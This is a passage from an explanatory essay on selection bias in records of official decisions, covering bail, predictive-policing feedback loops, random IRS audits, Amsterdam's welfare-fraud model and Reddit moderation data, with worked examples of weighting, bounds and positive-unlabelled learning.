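Two models can get similar test scores while making different predictions. Both could predict a 4% risk for the kind of defendant whom judges release, while for the kind whom judges jail, one predicts 5% and the other 60%. A test on released defendants includes almost nobody of the second kind, so the models would get nearly the same score. Testing on jailed defendants does not help. The "as recorded" method scored highest on that test with all three types of model, but its training labels came from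 the same enforced appearances as the test labels. The cardiac arrest study also found similar scores and conflicting predictions.

The choice therefore depends on which assumption is most credible, and the two simplest are hard to defend. Keeping the labels as recorded teaches a model that the defendants who worried judges most are among the safest. Treating detention as failure assumes that judges were right about everyone they detained. Schoeffer and colleagues note that biomedical researchers very often make the equivalent assumption about doctors who withdraw treatment, and that it can create self-fulfilling prophecies. In bail, a high risk score could lead a judge to jail someone, who would then be labelled as a failure to appear in the next model's training data. Defendants would also struggle to contest this label, since they cannot prove what they would have done if released.

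### Weighting the released defendants

*Propensity weighting* uses the released defendants to represent the jailed ones. Let S be 1 if the judge released the defendant, and let Y be 1 if the defendant would fail to appear if released. The modeller first estimates P(S = 1 | X), the probability of release given the case file X. This step is easy to test because the file records the judge's decision in every case. The modeller then weights each released defendant by 1/P(S = 1 | X) and trains the model on the weighted cases.

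The next table applies this to 1,000 invented defendants whose files record only whether they had missed a hearing before.

| Earlier missed hearing? | Defendants | Released | Failed to appear | Weight | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 600 | 540 (90%) | 27 | 1.11 | 30 |
| Yes | 400 | 100 (25%) | 30 | 4 | 120 |
| Total | 1,000 | 640 | 57 | | 150 |

Among the released defendants, 8.9% failed to appear. Counting jailed defendants as having appeared would lower the rate to 5.7%. Weighting gives an estimate of 15%, which is correct if jailed and released defendants in the same group are equally likely to miss a hearing.

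The weights don't change the estimates of 5% and 30% for the two groups, because everyone in a group has the same weight. A model flexible enough to treat the groups separately would learn these figures without them, which may be why reweighting made so little difference in Pennsylvania.

Weighting fails if some kinds of defendant have no chance of release. According to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, New Hampshire can deny bail to anyone arrested for murder or for violating a domestic violence protective order. If judges never release such people, there are no released defendants like them to give extra weight to. If release is very rare, the few who are released get very large weights, and the estimate depends heavily on what they did.

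Facts missing from the file cause a less visible failure. Suppose judges released 100 of the 400 defendants in the second group because an employer vouched for them in court, and the file does not mention this. Suppose also that half of the other 300 would have missed their hearings if released. The group's true rate is then 180 out of 400, or 45%, and the rate for all defendants is 21%. Every number in the table stays the same, so the weighted estimates are still 30% and 15%. Selection is not ignorable here, because the employer's support affects both release and appearance.

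Pennsylvania judges see bail reports that contain much more information than the dataset, but it is less clear whether the extra information helps them predict the outcome. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it. If the extra information those judges used was mostly unrelated to the outcome, selection based on it would add little bias to the training data. But the other 10% may have seen something relevant, and facts that mislead judges can also be related to the outcome.

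A researcher can also try to add the missing facts to the data. *Triage Score* (2026), which analyses a randomised trial in Utah, includes the text of the affidavits that set out the grounds for each arrest. The affidavits would not capture what an employer said at the hearing.

### Filling in the missing labels

*Imputation* gives each jailed defendant a label based on similar defendants whom judges released. In the example, 30% of the released defendants with an earlier missed hearing failed to appear. If each of the 300 jailed ones gets a label of 0.3, they add 90 failures to the 30 on record, and the group's rate is again 30%. Imputation therefore fails in the employer example for the same reason as weighting, because defendants with the same file do not behave alike if judges sorted them by something outside the file. A majority vote among similar cases would be worse. Since most of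 the released defendants appeared, all 300 jailed ones would get the label "appeared", and the estimate would fall to 7.5%.

Where there are no similar released defendants, *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* suggests using the officials' judgment. The modeller first predicts the officials' decisions from the file. If the estimated chance of a decision that reveals the outcome is below a small threshold (5% in the experiments), the modeller uses the officials' own prediction of the outcome as the label. Weighting then corrects the remaining cases.

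The researchers tested this on reports to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. They used only the first report about each of 47,305 children, and the label was whether authorities placed the child outside the home within two years. Few reports were so weak that nearly every worker would have dismissed them, and the extra labels did not change overall performance. The researchers then altered the data to create many such reports. A model trained only on investigated reports did very poorly in part of its range, and a test on investigated reports alone did not detect the problem. However, the alteration guaranteed that the workers were right, so the experiment cannot show how far to trust real officials.

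Bail is a hard case for this method, because judges may agree for reasons unrelated to prediction. If every judge jails people accused of murder because the law requires it, their agreement is weak evidence about whether those defendants would come to court.

Experts can also estimate the unseen outcomes. Schoeffer and colleagues had 38 specialists judge whether patients might have recovered if treatment had continued. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses expert judgments for testing as well, scoring a model against real outcomes where they exist and against the experts' guesses elsewhere. For bail, a panel would help most if it had the facts the judge saw, but its labels would still be opinions about an event that never took place.

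### Learning from differences between judges

Leniency can help to train a model as well as to test one. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* treats the choice of judge as an *instrumental variable*, something that affects who gets released but is otherwise unrelated to the defendants' risk. For a lenient judge L and a strict judge M, let r be the share of each judge's defendants who get released, and f the share who get released and then fail to appear. The paper's formula then reduces to

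P(Y = 1 | X) = (f_L − f_M) / (r_L − r_M).

Suppose the 1,000 defendants in the contraction example all had the same file. The lenient judge released 150 more of them than the strict judge and had 30 more failures to appear, so the formula gives 30/150, or 20%. Only 11% of all the released defendants failed to appear. That rate is lower because both judges released the defendants who seemed safest.

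Random assignment gives both judges the same mix of defendants, so unrecorded facts do not bias the comparison between them. They can still bias an estimate for the whole group. If the lenient judge releases everybody the strict judge would, then 20% is the failure rate among the 150 defendants they disagree about. That rate applies to all 500 defendants only if, among those with the same file, the gap between the judges' chances of releasing someone is unrelated to that person's risk. Judges who see more than the file will probably agree about the safest and the most worrying defendants and differ over those in between. A 20% rate would mean 100 failures among the 500. The lenient judge's released defendants account for 50, so the formula implies that half of the 100 defendants whom that judge jailed would have failed to appear, though nobody observed those outcomes. The paper calls the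 conditions for an exact answer overly strong.

*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) uses a hypothetical "supremely lenient" judge who releases nearly everyone. The failure rate among the defendants this judge releases would be close to the rate for all defendants. If no such judge exists, researchers can extrapolate from real ones. In the example, the failure rate is 8% for the judge who releases half of the defendants and 12.5% for the one who releases 80%. A straight line through these points reaches 15.5% at full release, well below the formula's 20%, and a curve would give a different answer. The extrapolation is safer if the most lenient judge already releases nearly everyone.

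Both approaches also assume that judges affect appearance only by releasing or jailing people. If lenient judges also order more court-date reminders, for example, their released defendants will appear more often, and the estimated risk will be too low.

### Best and worst cases

As with settled lawsuits, the data alone give only a range. It runs from the rate of non-appearance if all the jailed defendants would have appeared to the rate if none would:

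P(Y = 1, S = 1 | X) ≤ P(Y = 1 | X) ≤ P(Y = 1, S = 1 | X) + P(S = 0 | X).

For the 400 defendants with an earlier missed hearing, the range is 7.5% to 82.5% (30/400 to 330/400). For the other 600, it is 4.5% to 14.5%. Each range is as wide as the share of that group in jail. These *bounds* hold whatever the judges knew. The first range includes the true rate of 45% from the employer example, but it is too wide to help in deciding whom to release.

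Random assignment can narrow the range of possible failure rates. In the example with two judges, the failure rate could be anywhere from 4% to 54% based on the strict judge's cases alone, but only from 10% to 30% based on the lenient judge's. Because random assignment gave both judges the same mix of defendants, the narrower range applies to the strict judge's cases too. The 20% and 15.5% estimates both fall within it.

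A modeller can also assume a limit on how much jailed defendants differ from released ones. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, recommend reporting bounds under such limits, justified by knowledge of the field. If jailed defendants with an earlier missed hearing are at least as likely to fail as released ones, but at most twice as likely, the range for that group's failure rate shrinks to between 30% and 52.5%. But if unrecorded facts help judges spot risk so well that the jailed defendants are three times as likely to fail, the true rate is 75%, outside the range.

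Steging and Zbiegień suggest using the "as recorded" and "detention as failure" methods as lower and upper bounds. This could work, provided the modeller does not rebalance the data separately after each labelling. If half of the cases in every training set are failures, both models' predictions will average about 50%, and much of the gap between the two bounds will disappear.

Comparing two judges' mistakes does not require bounds, even though the number of people each judge jailed needlessly is unknown. Suppose T of each judge's 500 defendants would fail to appear if free. The strict judge released 20 of these and jailed the other T − 20. That judge jailed 250 people in total, so 250 − (T − 20), or 270 − T, of them would have appeared. The lenient judge released 50 of the T and jailed 100 people in total, so 100 − (T − 50), or 150 − T, of them would have appeared. T cancels when the second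 number is subtracted from the first, so the strict judge jailed 120 more people needlessly. Ben-Michael and colleagues use the same cancellation to compare judges with and without an algorithm's advice.

An algorithm that has never made real decisions is harder to assess. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the problem at a company that made small loans. The data showed what happened when loan officers approved an applicant whom the algorithm would have rejected, but not when they rejected one whom it would have approved. Only those rejected applicants make the comparison uncertain, so the bounds are narrow if there are few of them. Combining data from a more permissive and a less permissive group of officers can narrow the bounds further than contraction does.

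Bounds also work for missing verdicts. Helland and Yoon, in *Multilevel Selection in Litigation Data*, applied them to lawsuits that settle or that plaintiffs drop. They found that some earlier conclusions about making the loser pay the winner's legal costs may not hold under the most extreme forms of selection.

Observing more outcomes is the surest way to narrow a range. *Hidden Tails* (2026) ranks possible observations by how much uncertainty each would remove relative to its cost. A tax office can act on such a ranking by auditing some returns at random, but a court can hardly release defendants it considers dangerous just to find out whether they return to court.

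## Arrests and tax audits: records of where officials looked

A court has a file on every defendant, jailed or released, so a researcher at least knows whose outcome is missing. Police have no file on a drug sale that no officer saw. Their records mix what people did with where officers were looking:

recorded violations = violations × chance of inspection × chance of a finding.

Inspection means an official is in a position to notice the violation, because a patrol is on the street or an auditor has opened the tax return. The chance of a finding is the chance that the official then notices the violation and records it. A model trained on recorded violations predicts the product of the chances of a violation, an inspection and a finding, and the records alone are not enough to separate the three.

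### Two districts with equal crime

Suppose North and South each have 1,000 drug offences a month, and the police send 60 of their 100 patrols to North and 40 to South.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Offences | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance that a patrol comes across an offence | 6% | 4% |
| Chance that the patrol then records it | 50% | 50% |
| Recorded offences | 30 | 20 |

Anyone who mistook recorded offences for actual crime would think North had 50% more crime than South. If next month's patrols are assigned in proportion to the records, 60 go to North again and the counts are again 30 and 20, so each month's figures seem to confirm the plan. If all 100 patrols go to the district with the higher count, they record 50 offences in North and none in South. South then looks free of crime, and the records can't show otherwise until patrols return.

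The police could spot the mistake by counting patrols as well as offences. North has 30 recorded offences from 60 patrols and South has 20 from 40, so both have half an offence per patrol. But arrest files leave out the patrols that found nothing, so a model trained on them has no total number of patrols from which to calculate this rate.

### The Oakland simulation

Kristian Lum and William Isaac made the best-known case that software could create such a loop, in *To predict and serve?* (2016). They applied the published algorithm behind PredPol, a program police departments use to decide where to patrol, to Oakland police records of drug crime. Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* (2016) reports that the records already showed 200 times more drug arrests in West Oakland and near International Boulevard than in other areas. For comparison,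 Lum and Isaac used a national health survey to estimate where the city's drug users lived.

Survey data show that people of all races use drugs at similar rates. According to The Markup's (2021) summary of the result, the algorithm would still have targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods disproportionately. When the simulation added the crimes that the extra officers would find there, the algorithm targeted those neighbourhoods even more.

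One objection is that drug users' homes are a poor guide to where drug crime happens. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), from the research group behind the study, replies that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession, which is more likely than dealing to occur near home. It adds that the loop would develop even if the survey estimates were wrong, because targeted patrols would make even representative data unrepresentative. The second reply is sound, but the claim that the records were biased to begin with still depends on the estimates.

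The simulation also didn't use predictions that a police department had acted on. PredPol's founders later studied Los Angeles and, according to The Markup, found that people of colour made up about the same share of arrests whether the software or human analysts picked the hot spots. This suggests that the software was no worse than the analysts, but it doesn't show that either was accurate, because analysts also work from police records.

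### Why small differences can grow

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the loop with an urn of coloured balls. Red balls stand for recorded crimes in one district and black balls for those in the other. Each day the police draw a ball, send their only officer to the matching district and put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. The model assumes that an officer finds crime at the true local rate, which is a favourable assumption for the police.

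Let x be North's share of the balls, and λ_N and λ_S the chances of finding a crime on a visit to each district. The probability that the next new ball belongs to North is

xλ_N / (xλ_N + (1 − x)λ_S).

If the two crime rates are equal, this is x. The urn doesn't tend towards an even split, so North's long-run share depends on the starting records and early luck. If the urn starts with 60 North balls and 40 South balls, that share lands between about 50% and 70% in 95% of runs. If it starts with 6 and 4, the range is 30% to 86%.

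If the crime rates differ at all, the district with more crime gets a larger share of the new balls than it already has, so its share keeps growing towards 100%. In Ensign and colleagues' example, the two districts have crime rates of 11% and 10%, and the first eventually gets all the patrols.

The split between the two districts can take a very long time to become lopsided. If they start with equal counts and the urn keeps every ball, a rough calculation that ignores chance puts the split at 60 to 40 once the quieter district's count has grown 58-fold, and at 90 to 10 only after that count has grown about 3.5 billion-fold. The split shifts much faster in a system that discards old records. If each month's patrols follow only the previous month's records, the ratio between the districts grows by a tenth every month, so the split passes 60 to 40 in the fifth month and reaches 90 to 10 in about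 two years. The researchers' simulations of PredPol used only the latest 180 days of data, so they are closer to the fast case.

Crimes that residents report slow the runaway, because people call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. Ensign and colleagues estimated 3.69 drug incidents a day in Oakland's busiest area and 2.82 in the next busiest, so a fair split would send 56.7% of patrols to the first. Using only the crimes that officers discover, the urn sends 100% there. If reports and discoveries count equally, the busier area's share settles where

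x = (λ_N·x + λ_N) / (λ_N·x + λ_S·(1 − x) + λ_N + λ_S),

with the busier area as North. The top line adds its discoveries to its reports, and the bottom line does the same for both areas together. With the Oakland rates, x comes to about 60%, which is a modest error. However, this assumes that residents report crime at the true rate everywhere. In practice, victims report some crimes far more often than others, and drug possession usually has no victim to report it.

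*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) used real crime data from Baltimore and found that the loop is common but not inevitable. In most scenarios, all three systems tested treated racial groups less equally over time. The exceptions came when the pattern of reported crime shifted and drew the police to other neighbourhoods. The urn has no such shifts because its crime rates never change.

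### Correcting for patrols

Ensign and colleagues propose leaving some discovered crimes out of the data. If 90% of patrols go to one district, they would leave out 90% of the crimes discovered there and 10% of those discovered in the other. The chance of adding a North record on a given day is then x·λ_N·(1 − x), and the chance of adding a South one is (1 − x)·λ_S·x. Both contain the factor x(1 − x), so new records arrive in the ratio of the true crime rates. In the example with 30 and 20 records, keeping 40% of North's 30 and 60% of South's 20 leaves 12 each.

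Weighting each record by the inverse of its district's share of patrols has the same effect without discarding data, much as propensity weighting does for released defendants. Reported crimes don't need this correction because patrols did not produce them. When the researchers filtered PredPol's inputs this way, its predictions fluctuated around the correct ratio but were still very noisy.

The correction adjusts for the chance of inspection but not for the chance of a finding. Suppose patrols are split evenly and come across 5% of the offences in each district, but officers record 60% of what they see in North and 40% in South. The records are again 30 and 20. The correction now keeps half of each district's records, so North still appears to have 50% more crime. Only someone who knows how officers behave on the street can tell this case from the original one.

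The method also requires a log of where patrols went, which old arrest files may not include, and it cannot help with a district that no patrol visits. Ensign and colleagues tested it on only two districts at a time and warn that it may fail if discovered and reported crimes do not track the true crime rates.

A police force could avoid part of the problem by sending, say, 10 of every 100 patrols to districts chosen at random and estimating crime rates from those 10 alone. The other 90 could go to the districts with the highest estimated rates. Estimates from so few patrols would be imprecise, but the feedback loop could not distort them.

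### Conduct measured without the police

To measure how far sanctions differ from conduct, researchers need data on conduct that doesn't come from officials, such as phone location data that show how fast people drive. *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (2025) compared the speeds of 222,838 Lyft drivers in Florida with their speeding citations. At the same speed, drivers from racial and ethnic minorities were 24% to 33% more likely than white drivers to get a citation.

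If minority drivers made up half of all drivers and sped as often as the other half, a gap of this size would give them 55% to 57% of all citations. A model trained on those citations would learn that minority drivers speed more. Professional drivers may not be typical of all drivers, but the comparison among them is unusually direct.

Violent crime shows a different pattern. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) found that the likelihood of a violent crime leading to an arrest varied widely by offence and place. For assault and robbery, arrest rates were generally higher for white offenders, largely because places with a larger share of Black offenders had lower arrest rates overall. One possible reason is that a history of over-policing has made Black communities less willing to cooperate with the police. When the researchers tried to adjust for the crimes' characteristics,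 the size and even the direction of the racial gap depended on which crimes they included.

Applying the speeding result to robbery would therefore make the record less accurate. A modeller needs a separate correction for each offence, and probably for each place. According to the paper, risk scores trained on arrests can greatly underestimate reoffending by sex offenders, whose crimes seldom lead to an arrest.

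### Random tax audits

Tax audits have two advantages over arrests as training data. An audit that finds nothing still leaves a record, and a tax agency can audit a return without suspecting anything, which makes an unbiased sample possible.

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does this through its National Research Program. The program's first round covered about 47,000 randomly selected returns for the 2001 tax year, according to GAO's *Tax Administration*, a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. In 2007 the IRS (2007) announced smaller annual rounds of about 13,000, partly to keep its tools for selecting ordinary audits up to date. The aim, as TIGTA's *National Research Program Tax Return Selection Process* (2022) puts it, is a statistically valid picture of how taxpayers comply. (TIGTA is the Treasury's inspector general for tax.)

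The sample is stratified, so some kinds of tax return are more likely to be selected than others. The IRS sets these probabilities itself, so it can correct for them by weighting each return. Researchers who study bail can only estimate the probability that a defendant is released.

Auditors check these returns almost line by line but still miss some underreporting. According to GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), the IRS adjusts for this with a statistical technique that raises its estimate of individual underreporting from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. If the adjustment is right, the auditors found only about half of the money. GAO criticised the IRS for not analysing what causes the undetected half, so the adjusted figure is uncertain. Random selection removes selection bias from the audits but leaves label noise, and most of the errors are violations labelled "no violation".

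Random audits are also expensive, since many find little. The IRS has been piloting an AI method that steers the research sample towards returns likely to contain errors. The sample can still serve as a benchmark as long as every kind of return keeps a known chance of selection that isn't too small. If the model reduced some of those chances to zero, the benchmark would start to depend on earlier beliefs about who cheats.

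### Choosing what an audit model predicts

Random audits let researchers investigate a racial gap in ordinary audits. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) studied about 148 million returns for the 2014 tax year, of which the IRS had picked 780,627 for ordinary audits. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

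The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from the person's name and neighbourhood. They then calculated the gap in two ways, one that should understate it and one that should overstate it. About 2.5 million returns matched to North Carolina voter records, which list race, supported treating the two figures as bounds.

Most of the gap arose among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for working people on low and middle incomes. The credit is refundable, so the government pays out any amount above the tax owed. Computers select most of the audits for this group without using race. Elzayn and colleagues used the random audits to estimate how much tax people of each race had underreported, and found that the IRS audited Black claimants more often than other claimants at every level of underreporting.

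To find out why, they took credit claimants from 71,878 random audits as a small population with known true answers. They ranked the returns by different criteria and simulated auditing the top 1.45%, the share the IRS had actually audited. The "predicted" rows use a machine learning model trained on the random audits. The "true" rows are ideals, because nobody knows the amounts in advance.

| Returns audited | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants | Average underreporting |
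|---|---|---|---|
| Those the IRS picked | 3.00% | 1.04% | |
| Largest predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| Largest true credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Largest predicted underreporting of any kind | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| Largest true underreporting of any kind | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |

The direction of the gap depends on what the model predicts, because the people who overclaim credits tend to differ from those who hide income. When the target was true credit overclaims, 80% of the selected returns wrongly claimed a dependent, usually a child. Black claimants made this mistake more often than other claimants (27% against 16%). The researchers suggest that family structure and the credit's rules contribute, since someone who lives with an unmarried partner generally can't claim the partner's child. When the target was all underreporting, 86% of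 the selected returns understated business income, and the people who hid the most were disproportionately not Black.

Inaccurate prediction adds to the gap. Predicted overclaims produce a difference of 1.75 percentage points between the two groups, compared with 1.08 for true overclaims. This may be because the IRS uses birth certificates to check who may claim a child, and the father's details are missing more often for children claimed by Black taxpayers.

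The IRS keeps its selection method confidential, so the simulation can't prove that the choice of target caused the real gap. But the explanation is convincing, because the IRS says publicly that its main program for auditing these claimants looks for credit errors, and simulating that target produces audit rates close to the real ones.

Targeting all underreporting would raise the cost of auditing claimants nearly tenfold, because the share of audits involving substantial business income would rise from 3% to 93%. Each of those audits costs the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants. Elzayn and colleagues calculate that the additional tax found would far exceed the additional cost.

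If only 3% of the returns in ordinary audits had substantial business income, a model trained on them would have few examples of the largest violations and many of wrongly claimed children. It would then recommend more audits of parents, creating the same feedback loop as with police patrols. The random audits break this loop by covering returns that neither the old model nor its successor would have picked.

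### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam had no comparable benchmark when it built Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. Until 2007 the city had visited every applicant at home, which would have produced records without this kind of selection. By the time it designed the model in 2019, caseworkers were picking out applications they considered suspicious. The city trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which republished a joint investigation by three news organisations.

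Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* shows that more than half of the model's training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with. The city also admitted that the label was open to interpretation. The training data therefore had selection bias as well as label noise, and investigators' own prejudices could have contributed to both.

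The high share of positive labels in the training data inflates the scores. Smart Check flagged any application that scored above 0.56. If half of the training cases were positive but only 7% of real applications deserved an investigation, and the two sets were otherwise alike, an application that scored 0.56 would have about a 9% chance of deserving one.

The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out nationality, gender and age. In a test with no consequences for applicants, run on applications from 2021 and 2022, it still wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city had chosen to equalise the share of each group that was wrongly flagged. Another common measure, the share of flags that were wrong,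 showed bias against Dutch applicants, at 40% compared with 33% for non-Dutch applicants.

Amsterdam reweighted the training data to reduce the gap in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western applicants. Among cases labelled worth investigating, it gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western ones, and it did the opposite among the remaining cases. The gap almost disappeared. Weights that correct for patrols are based on the chance that a case entered the record, so they can recover the true rate if that chance is correct. Amsterdam instead chose its weights to even out a result, and they contained no information about applicants whom caseworkers had never investigated.

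The improvement did not last when the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the reweighted model in mid-2023. The model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It was also 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, whereas the first version had wrongly flagged men more often. Chance may account for part of the reversal in such a small sample, and the published results do not explain the rest.

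The model also failed at its main purpose. In *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the public Algorithm Register, the city had promised fewer unnecessary investigations. But Smart Check flagged more applications than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would have fixed the excess of flags but not the new bias.

The project's manager wanted another year of testing but conceded that the city could not say for certain that the model did not discriminate. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. He later explained that an algorithm with so much bias would have been very difficult to justify. Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, who were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, according to the city's analysis.

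## Online moderation: which posts are removed and which removals are appealed

Unlike a police force, a website usually has a record of everything its users did, including posts no moderator looked at, so researchers can check what moderators missed. Models that predict moderation are seldom trained on the results of such checks. They usually learn from removed posts and treat every post that was left up as acceptable.

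### From a post to a removal

Reddit consists of thousands of communities, called subreddits, where volunteers enforce their own rules. A comment can disappear from one in two main ways. AutoModerator, a bot that the volunteers configure, removes comments that match their filters, such as a list of banned words. Any other comment stays online unless a reader reports it or a moderator happens to see it, and the moderator then decides to remove it. For a comment that breaks a rule,

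chance of removal = chance that the filter catches it + chance that it gets past the filter × chance that a moderator sees it × chance that the moderator removes it.

Each of these chances can depend on the wording or the topic.

Large platforms automate more of the process. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, keeps banks of images and videos that its reviewers have judged to break the rules, and software removes further copies. The Oversight Board, an independent body that rules on some of Meta's decisions, describes one mistake in its five-year review, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*. A reviewer wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to a bank. Such a mistake can lead to the removal of thousands or even millions of posts. In a training set, these removals would look like separate labels, although they all come from a single decision.

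Meta told the Board that the Arabic word "shaheed", loosely translated as "martyr", had led to more removals than any other word. Meta had been removing posts that used the word near the name of a person or group it considered dangerous, whether or not the post praised them. It has since relaxed the rule, but a model trained on the older removals would still treat the word as strong evidence of a violation.

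Platforms sometimes remove accounts for reasons unrelated to the content of their posts. In October 2026 Meta took down accounts belonging to the "No Kings" protest movement shortly before nationwide demonstrations. According to The National's *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (2026), the company blamed an automated check that had reacted mainly to a spike in an account's "reading" behaviour. A dataset that paired the account's posts with the sanction would label ordinary political messages as violations.

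The number of user reports depends partly on how easy it is to make one. Punto Informatico's *DSA*, an Italian news report from November 2026, says that reporting illegal content on Facebook or Instagram took 11 to 20 clicks, and that Meta has promised the European Commission to cut this to two. If reports increase as a result, the record will show more violations even if what people post stays the same.

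### The Reddit removal dataset

Much of the research on predicting moderation uses one collection of Reddit comments, which Eshwar Chandrasekharan and colleagues published in 2018. Starting in May 2016, they saved comments from 100 of the most popular English-language communities as people posted them. They checked each comment 24 hours later and kept the original text of those that a "removed" tag had replaced. After discarding comments by AutoModerator accounts, they had 2,831,664 removed comments, with at least 5,000 from each community.

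This collection contains no surviving comments, so later researchers have collected some themselves. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities*, Park, Seering and Bernstein (2022) sampled comments evenly across the same 11 months from public archives and discarded any that moderators had removed. Three of the communities no longer existed, which left 97. They used equal numbers of surviving and removed comments from each community, because a model trained on the natural proportions could do well by always predicting "not removed".

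The 97 communities had about 253 million surviving comments in the period, so the collection implies that moderators removed roughly 1%, though it may have missed some removals. *Decoding the Rule Book*, a later study of the same data, gives a typical rate of about 5%. At either rate, balancing the data makes removals look far more common than they are.

In *Who, Why, and How*, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) identified 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit from 2021 to 2025 by searching for public explanations addressed to the user whose post had been removed. The data therefore omit removals without a public explanation. The study also found that users were most likely to cut back sharply on posting when the explanation came from a shared moderation-team account, and least likely when it came from a bot. Removals therefore affect which posts later datasets can collect.

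### How many violations moderators remove

Labelling every surviving comment "no violation" assumes that moderators saw every comment and removed all those that broke a rule. Park and colleagues tested how wrong this assumption is, using eight norms that nearly all of the communities enforce, including those against personal attacks, bigotry and links to pornography.

Finding violations by reading random comments would have taken too long, so the researchers first trained a separate classifier on each community's removals. They treated a comment as a suspected violation if at least 80 of the 97 classifiers predicted that moderators would remove it. Trained crowd workers then reviewed a sample of these, with three reading each comment, and confirmed about one in five as violations. One researcher also read comments that the classifiers had not flagged and found that about 1% broke a norm.

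An estimated 6.25% of the comments still online from 2016–17 were violations (95% confidence interval 5.36% to 7.13%). Moderators had removed only 4.86% of all violations in that period, and 10.54% in a smaller sample from December 2020. The removal rate varied widely between norms.

| Kind of violation, 2016–17 | Share that moderators removed |
|---|---|
| Links to pornography | 34.5% |
| Abuse or criticism of moderators | 26.2% |
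| Telling someone they are too sensitive | 12.9% |
| Inflammatory political claims | 4.3% |
| Misogynistic or vulgar slurs | 4.1% |
| All eight norms | 4.9% |

The rates for pornographic links and abuse of moderators are uncertain because each made up less than 1% of the violations still online, which left few examples. Some communities explicitly allow vulgar or sexual comments. Crowd workers counted these as violations, but the communities' own moderators would not, so the study probably overstates how much moderators missed by their own standards. Even if half of the "violations" still online were acceptable where they appeared, moderators would have removed only about one in ten of the actual violations.

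The same figures imply that only about three in ten removed comments broke any of the eight norms. If 6.25% of 253 million surviving comments were violations, about 16 million violations stayed up and moderators removed roughly another 0.8 million, out of 2.8 million removals in the dataset. The other removed comments presumably broke local rules, such as those against going off topic, or were removed by mistake.

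### Learning when only some violations are marked

Machine learning researchers call this kind of data *positive and unlabelled*. A removal marks a violation, while a surviving comment may be either acceptable or a violation that nobody caught. To see what a model can still learn, suppose that moderators never remove an acceptable comment and catch each violation with the same probability, c. Then

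P(removed | X) = c × P(violation | X).

Because c is the same for every comment, a model that accurately predicts removals also ranks comments correctly by how likely they are to be violations, but its probabilities are lower than the probabilities of violation. If c is 5%, a comment that is certain to be a violation has only a 5% chance of removal, so a threshold of 50% would flag nothing. The threshold has to be half of c, or 2.5%, to flag the comments that are more likely than not to be violations.

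Balancing the training data moves the threshold again. It keeps all the removed comments and an equal number of the others, which multiplies the odds of removal by a constant. If 6% of comments are violations and moderators remove 5% of those, they remove 0.3% of all comments. The comments left up then outnumber the removed ones by 332 to 1, so balancing multiplies the odds by 332.

| True chance of a violation | Chance of removal | Score from a model trained on balanced data |
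|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.3% | 0.50 |
| 20% | 1% | 0.77 |
| 50% | 2.5% | 0.89 |
| 100% | 5% | 0.95 |

The model still ranks comments in the right order, but a comment that scores 0.5, the usual cut-off, is now only as likely to be a violation as the average comment, which has a 6% chance. Anyone who used that cut-off would wrongly accuse many people.

Setting the right threshold requires an estimate of c, the share of violations that moderators remove, and removal records alone are not enough to estimate it. If moderators remove 5% of the comments that contain a certain insult, all of those comments may be violations, with moderators noticing one in twenty, or only one in twenty may be a violation, with moderators catching every one. A modeller can estimate c by averaging the model's predicted chance of removal over a set of comments known to be violations, but someone has to identify those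 comments without relying on whether moderators removed them.

The ranking is no longer reliable if c depends on the kind of comment, as it did on Reddit. For example, a comment criticising the moderators might have a 30% chance of being a violation, and one with a vulgar slur a 90% chance. With the removal rates in the earlier table, the first has a 7.9% chance of removal (0.3 × 26.2%) and the second 3.7% (0.9 × 4.1%). A model trained on removals would rank the criticism as worse. Dividing each prediction by the table's rate for that kind of comment recovers 30% and 90%, much as counting patrols corrects arrest records. This works only if somebody has measured the rates and the model can classify comments by kind.

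### What a model trained on removals picks up

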